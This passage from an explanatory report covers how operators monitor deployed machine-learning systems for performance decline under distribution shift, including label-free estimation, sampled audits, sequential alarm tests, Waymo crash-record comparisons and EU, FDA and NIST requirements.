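ATC was the most accurate of the three in every row, but it did badly on new subgroups, such as a breed of dog that was missing from the training data for "dog". Garg and colleagues tuned a competing method on labelled data from familiar subgroups, but its estimates for new subgroups of living things were still wrong by 13 points on average. An operator who used ATC to check how well a system works for a new kind of customer would be relying on it where it is least accurate.

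#### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also proved that accuracy on unlabelled data cannot be determined without assumptions about the shift. Knowing the exact old distribution of inputs and answers, and the exact new distribution of inputs, is not enough to calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy. The assumptions must also determine how the new inputs relate to their answers.

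The flu clinic from earlier shows why. At first, 10% of its patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% have a fever, and so do 5% of the others. A model that diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever is wrong 5.5% of the time. The share of patients with a fever then rises from 13.5% to 30.5%. At least three explanations fit:

- It is flu season, and 30% of patients now have flu. This is label shift, and the model's error rate is 6.5%.
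- A nearby school has started sending every feverish child to the clinic, and the chance that a feverish patient has flu is the same as before. This is covariate shift, and the error rate is 11%.
- Another infection that causes fever is going round, and still only 10% of patients have flu. This is concept shift, and the error rate is 22.5%.

The model's inputs contain the same number of fevers in all three cases, and its confidence in its answers is the same. Any method that uses only those data must give the same estimate for all three, so it is wrong for at least two.

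Later work has not removed this obstacle. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) offers sharper guarantees for models trained without labels from the new setting, but notes that the term λ in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues still can't generally be estimated without such labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that research on estimating performance has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice, the population and the quality of the data may change together, for example when a hospital opens a new clinic and installs new record-keeping software.

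Label-free estimates can still help detect a large drop in performance. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most error-rate estimates from its preferred method were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. That is accurate enough to detect a rise from 5% to 40%, but not to distinguish 2% from 4%.

### Checking a random sample

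If staff check 200 of the insurer's 9,000 automatic payments at random and find 10 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This estimate doesn't depend on assumptions about the kind of shift, as long as the sample is random and the staff judge the payments correctly.

Both conditions are easy to violate. If staff check only the payments the model was least sure about, they will probably overestimate the error rate. If they check only the payments customers complain about, they will miss most overpayments. Rare subgroups may also need extra checks, as in testing before release.

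Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a way to get more from the same number of checks. A second model judges all the cases, and the human checks correct its bias:

estimated error rate = judge's figure for the unchecked cases + (staff's figure − judge's figure) for the checked cases.

Suppose the judge flags 3% of the unchecked payments as wrong. Among the 200 checked payments, staff find 10 mistakes (5%), and the judge flags 5 of these (2.5%) and raises no false alarms. The estimated error rate is 3% + (5% − 2.5%) = 5.5%. The margin of error shrinks from about 3 percentage points to 2.2, as if staff had checked about 380 payments instead of 200. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the correction uses current human checks. A poor judge reduces the margin less,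 and the method can give it less weight.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

If the insurer tests every week for a rise in errors, using the usual 5% cut-off and a fresh sample each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93). If it instead adds each week's results to the earlier ones, the tests depend on one another, but repeated testing still raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the standard corrections for multiple tests are too cautious here because they ignore this dependence.

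They use a sequential test instead, which remains valid however often someone looks at the results. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where U is an upper bound on the error rate before release, L_t is a lower bound on the average error rate since release, after t labelled cases, and ε is the increase that the operator can tolerate. The test calculates L_t so that it has only a small chance of ever exceeding the true average, at any time. If U and L_t each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, even if conditions go on changing, as long as the cases are independent. It also allows labels to arrive late, though the alarm then comes late too.

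This protection slows the response. Zhang, Cai and colleagues gradually added more noise to the photographs given to an image classifier, with one human-labelled photograph and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the human labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

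In another experiment, they monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from existing benchmarks. From step 200, it received harder questions that it couldn't answer. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the judge's help and 530 without it. Alarms came earlier with a better judge, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a much weaker model.

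These delays would probably be longer in practice. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Many operators would consider that too high, and a stricter limit would make the alarms slower. Smaller declines also take longer to detect on average, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method.

The test also detects problems late because it tracks the average error rate since release. The longer a system has worked well, the more cases it takes for a later rise in errors to push the average over the operator's limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and a system's error rate suddenly rises from 5% to 25%. The average passes 10% about 333 cases later if the rise comes after 1,000 cases, and about 3,333 cases later if it comes after 10,000.

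As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This gives recent failures more weight, but a false alarm will usually happen eventually. The operator has to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms and accept the resulting detection delay.

### Responding to an alarm

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before release how to respond to alerts, including what to do immediately, how to assess the problem's effect and how to correct it. The right response depends on how much of the system's use the problem affects.

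When a system is unsure about a case, it can abstain or hand the case to a person. Suppose the insurer's model would get 500 of 10,000 claims wrong if it decided them all, and 300 of those mistakes are among the 1,000 claims it is least sure about. Sending those 1,000 to staff lowers the error rate on the rest from 5% to about 2.2%. This helps only if the staff are more accurate than the model on those claims and have time to read them. A change that makes the model less sure may double the number of handovers in the week when staff are busiest. Handing over only doubtful claims also means the insurer learns the correct answers only for those claims, so it should keep checking a random sample of the others.

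If a problem affects an identifiable part of a system's use, the operator can restrict that part and keep the rest running. The local news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* says Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 because it needed to improve how its cars handled construction zones. Federal records listed no Waymo crash connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so counting only crashes there would not have given Waymo a reason to pause.

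Retraining is appropriate once someone has confirmed that the population has changed and the new labels are sound. If failures are serious and nobody can find the cause or limit the affected use, the operator should withdraw the system. This is only possible if something can replace it. For example, a hospital that switches off its sepsis alerts needs nurses who still check patients for sepsis.

### What driverless-car records can show

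Companies and regulators publish unusually detailed records of driverless cars in use, but the records are easy to misinterpret. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds: disengagement reports, crash reports and studies that adjust for mileage.

#### Disengagement reports

A disengagement occurs when a test car's automation stops driving or its safety driver takes over. California has required companies to report these events along with the miles they tested. Ranking companies by disengagements per mile can be misleading, because a company can lower its rate by testing on easier roads or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer might also make the tests more dangerous.

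California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the reports record each company's own activity and are not comparisons between companies. The reports have also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has since changed its reporting rules, which also makes it difficult to compare results over time.

#### Crash reports

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months, a count that includes any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. Most of these crashes are minor. Only about 10.7% of Waymo's reported crashes between June 2025 and May 2026 caused any injury, and 40% of its collisions in Phoenix changed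 a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

Human drivers rarely report contact that slight. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, judged that human drivers would probably have reported only 22% of 736 driverless-car crashes to the police, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would make the driverless cars' crash rate look more than four times as high as it would in a like-for-like comparison.

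The federal reports also don't give the miles driven. A company that doubles its fleet will probably have about twice as many crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous. Lin and colleagues add that reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that several can describe the same crash. The reports are useful for finding particular faults, but not for ranking companies.

#### Mileage-adjusted studies

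Waymo's latest analysis covers 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three crashes is a small sample, but if the estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction is still at least about 85% after allowing for chance.

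The benchmark is therefore the more important uncertainty. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo starts from police records in the areas where it operates and applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. If 32% is the share of crashes that go unreported, removing the correction would lower the reduction from 82% to about 73%. If Waymo instead adds 32% to the reported crashes, it would fall to about 76%. Either way, the correction explains only a small part of the difference.

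Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison excludes freeways, covers areas with almost no snow, and does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo also doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but that figure assumes no deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was killed by another car. If deaths count regardless of fault, as they do in Waymo's comparison, this one raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

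IIHS's independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result, reporting 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, so it doesn't verify the figures for all 271 million. It also depended on companies' willingness to share data, because the researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, the one company with available mileage.

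The average combines very different results from different cities. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The overall figure therefore depends on each city's share of the miles driven. If human drivers crashed equally often in Phoenix and San Francisco, a fleet that drove 80% of its miles in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco would crash about 68% less often than they did. With an equal split, it would crash about 56% less often.

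Critics object to the choice of incidents counted and cars compared. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks company dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. He has a point, since a car that blocks a flooded junction for an hour adds nothing to a count of injury crashes. Other critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. That objection matters when judging whether Waymo's software drives better than a person in an equally modern car, but it matters less to a city deciding whether to allow the service, because its streets contain old cars too.

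IIHS's president, David Harkey, said current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), inconsistent reporting also leaves no common standard for comparing safety claims.

#### An evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparative claim from operational data should first write an "evaluation contract", a statement of the conditions under which the data would support the claim. The table applies their requirements to the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

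| What the contract specifies | Waymo's injury-crash claim |
|---|---|
| The capability, and whether the outcome measures it | Avoiding injury crashes, but not traffic jams or blocked roads |
| The exposure | 271 million miles without a human driver |
| The conditions | Five metropolitan areas, with no freeways and almost no snow |
| How the observations arise | Waymo reports every contact; the human figure comes from police records, with a correction |
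| Who has access and who checks | Waymo holds the mileage and builds the benchmark; IIHS studied a smaller, earlier set |

With those conditions attached, the claim looks well supported. The table gives no support for claims about snow, freeways or another company's cars.

Lin and colleagues propose the contract without new data and don't show that using one leads to better decisions. Their most practical recommendation is to plan the evaluation before release, because an operator often can't recover information it didn't record at the time. If the insurer filled in the same table for its claims model, it would soon notice that it has no observations for the 9,000 payments nobody checks.

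### What the rules require

The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to tell the organisations that use a system how accurate it is and which foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires providers to have a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data after release, and to carry it out. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* notes that the Act requires appropriate monitoring but doesn't prescribe techniques.

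*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

None of the three articles requires an operational profile. A provider could state an accuracy of 92% and list the circumstances that lower it without saying how common they were in its test, so a hospital couldn't calculate what accuracy to expect on its own wards.

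In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make to an AI model, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan makes it easier to retrain a model when performance falls, but it doesn't ensure that anyone notices when a hospital's laboratory or patients change.

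The FDA addressed that gap in September 2025 by opening a public consultation to gather evidence on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use and how to detect a decline. The consultation did not itself create any duty to monitor.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends that organisations monitor how a system functions and behaves in use. The framework applies to every kind of AI system, so each organisation has to decide which conditions to record, how many cases to check and how large a decline should trigger a response.
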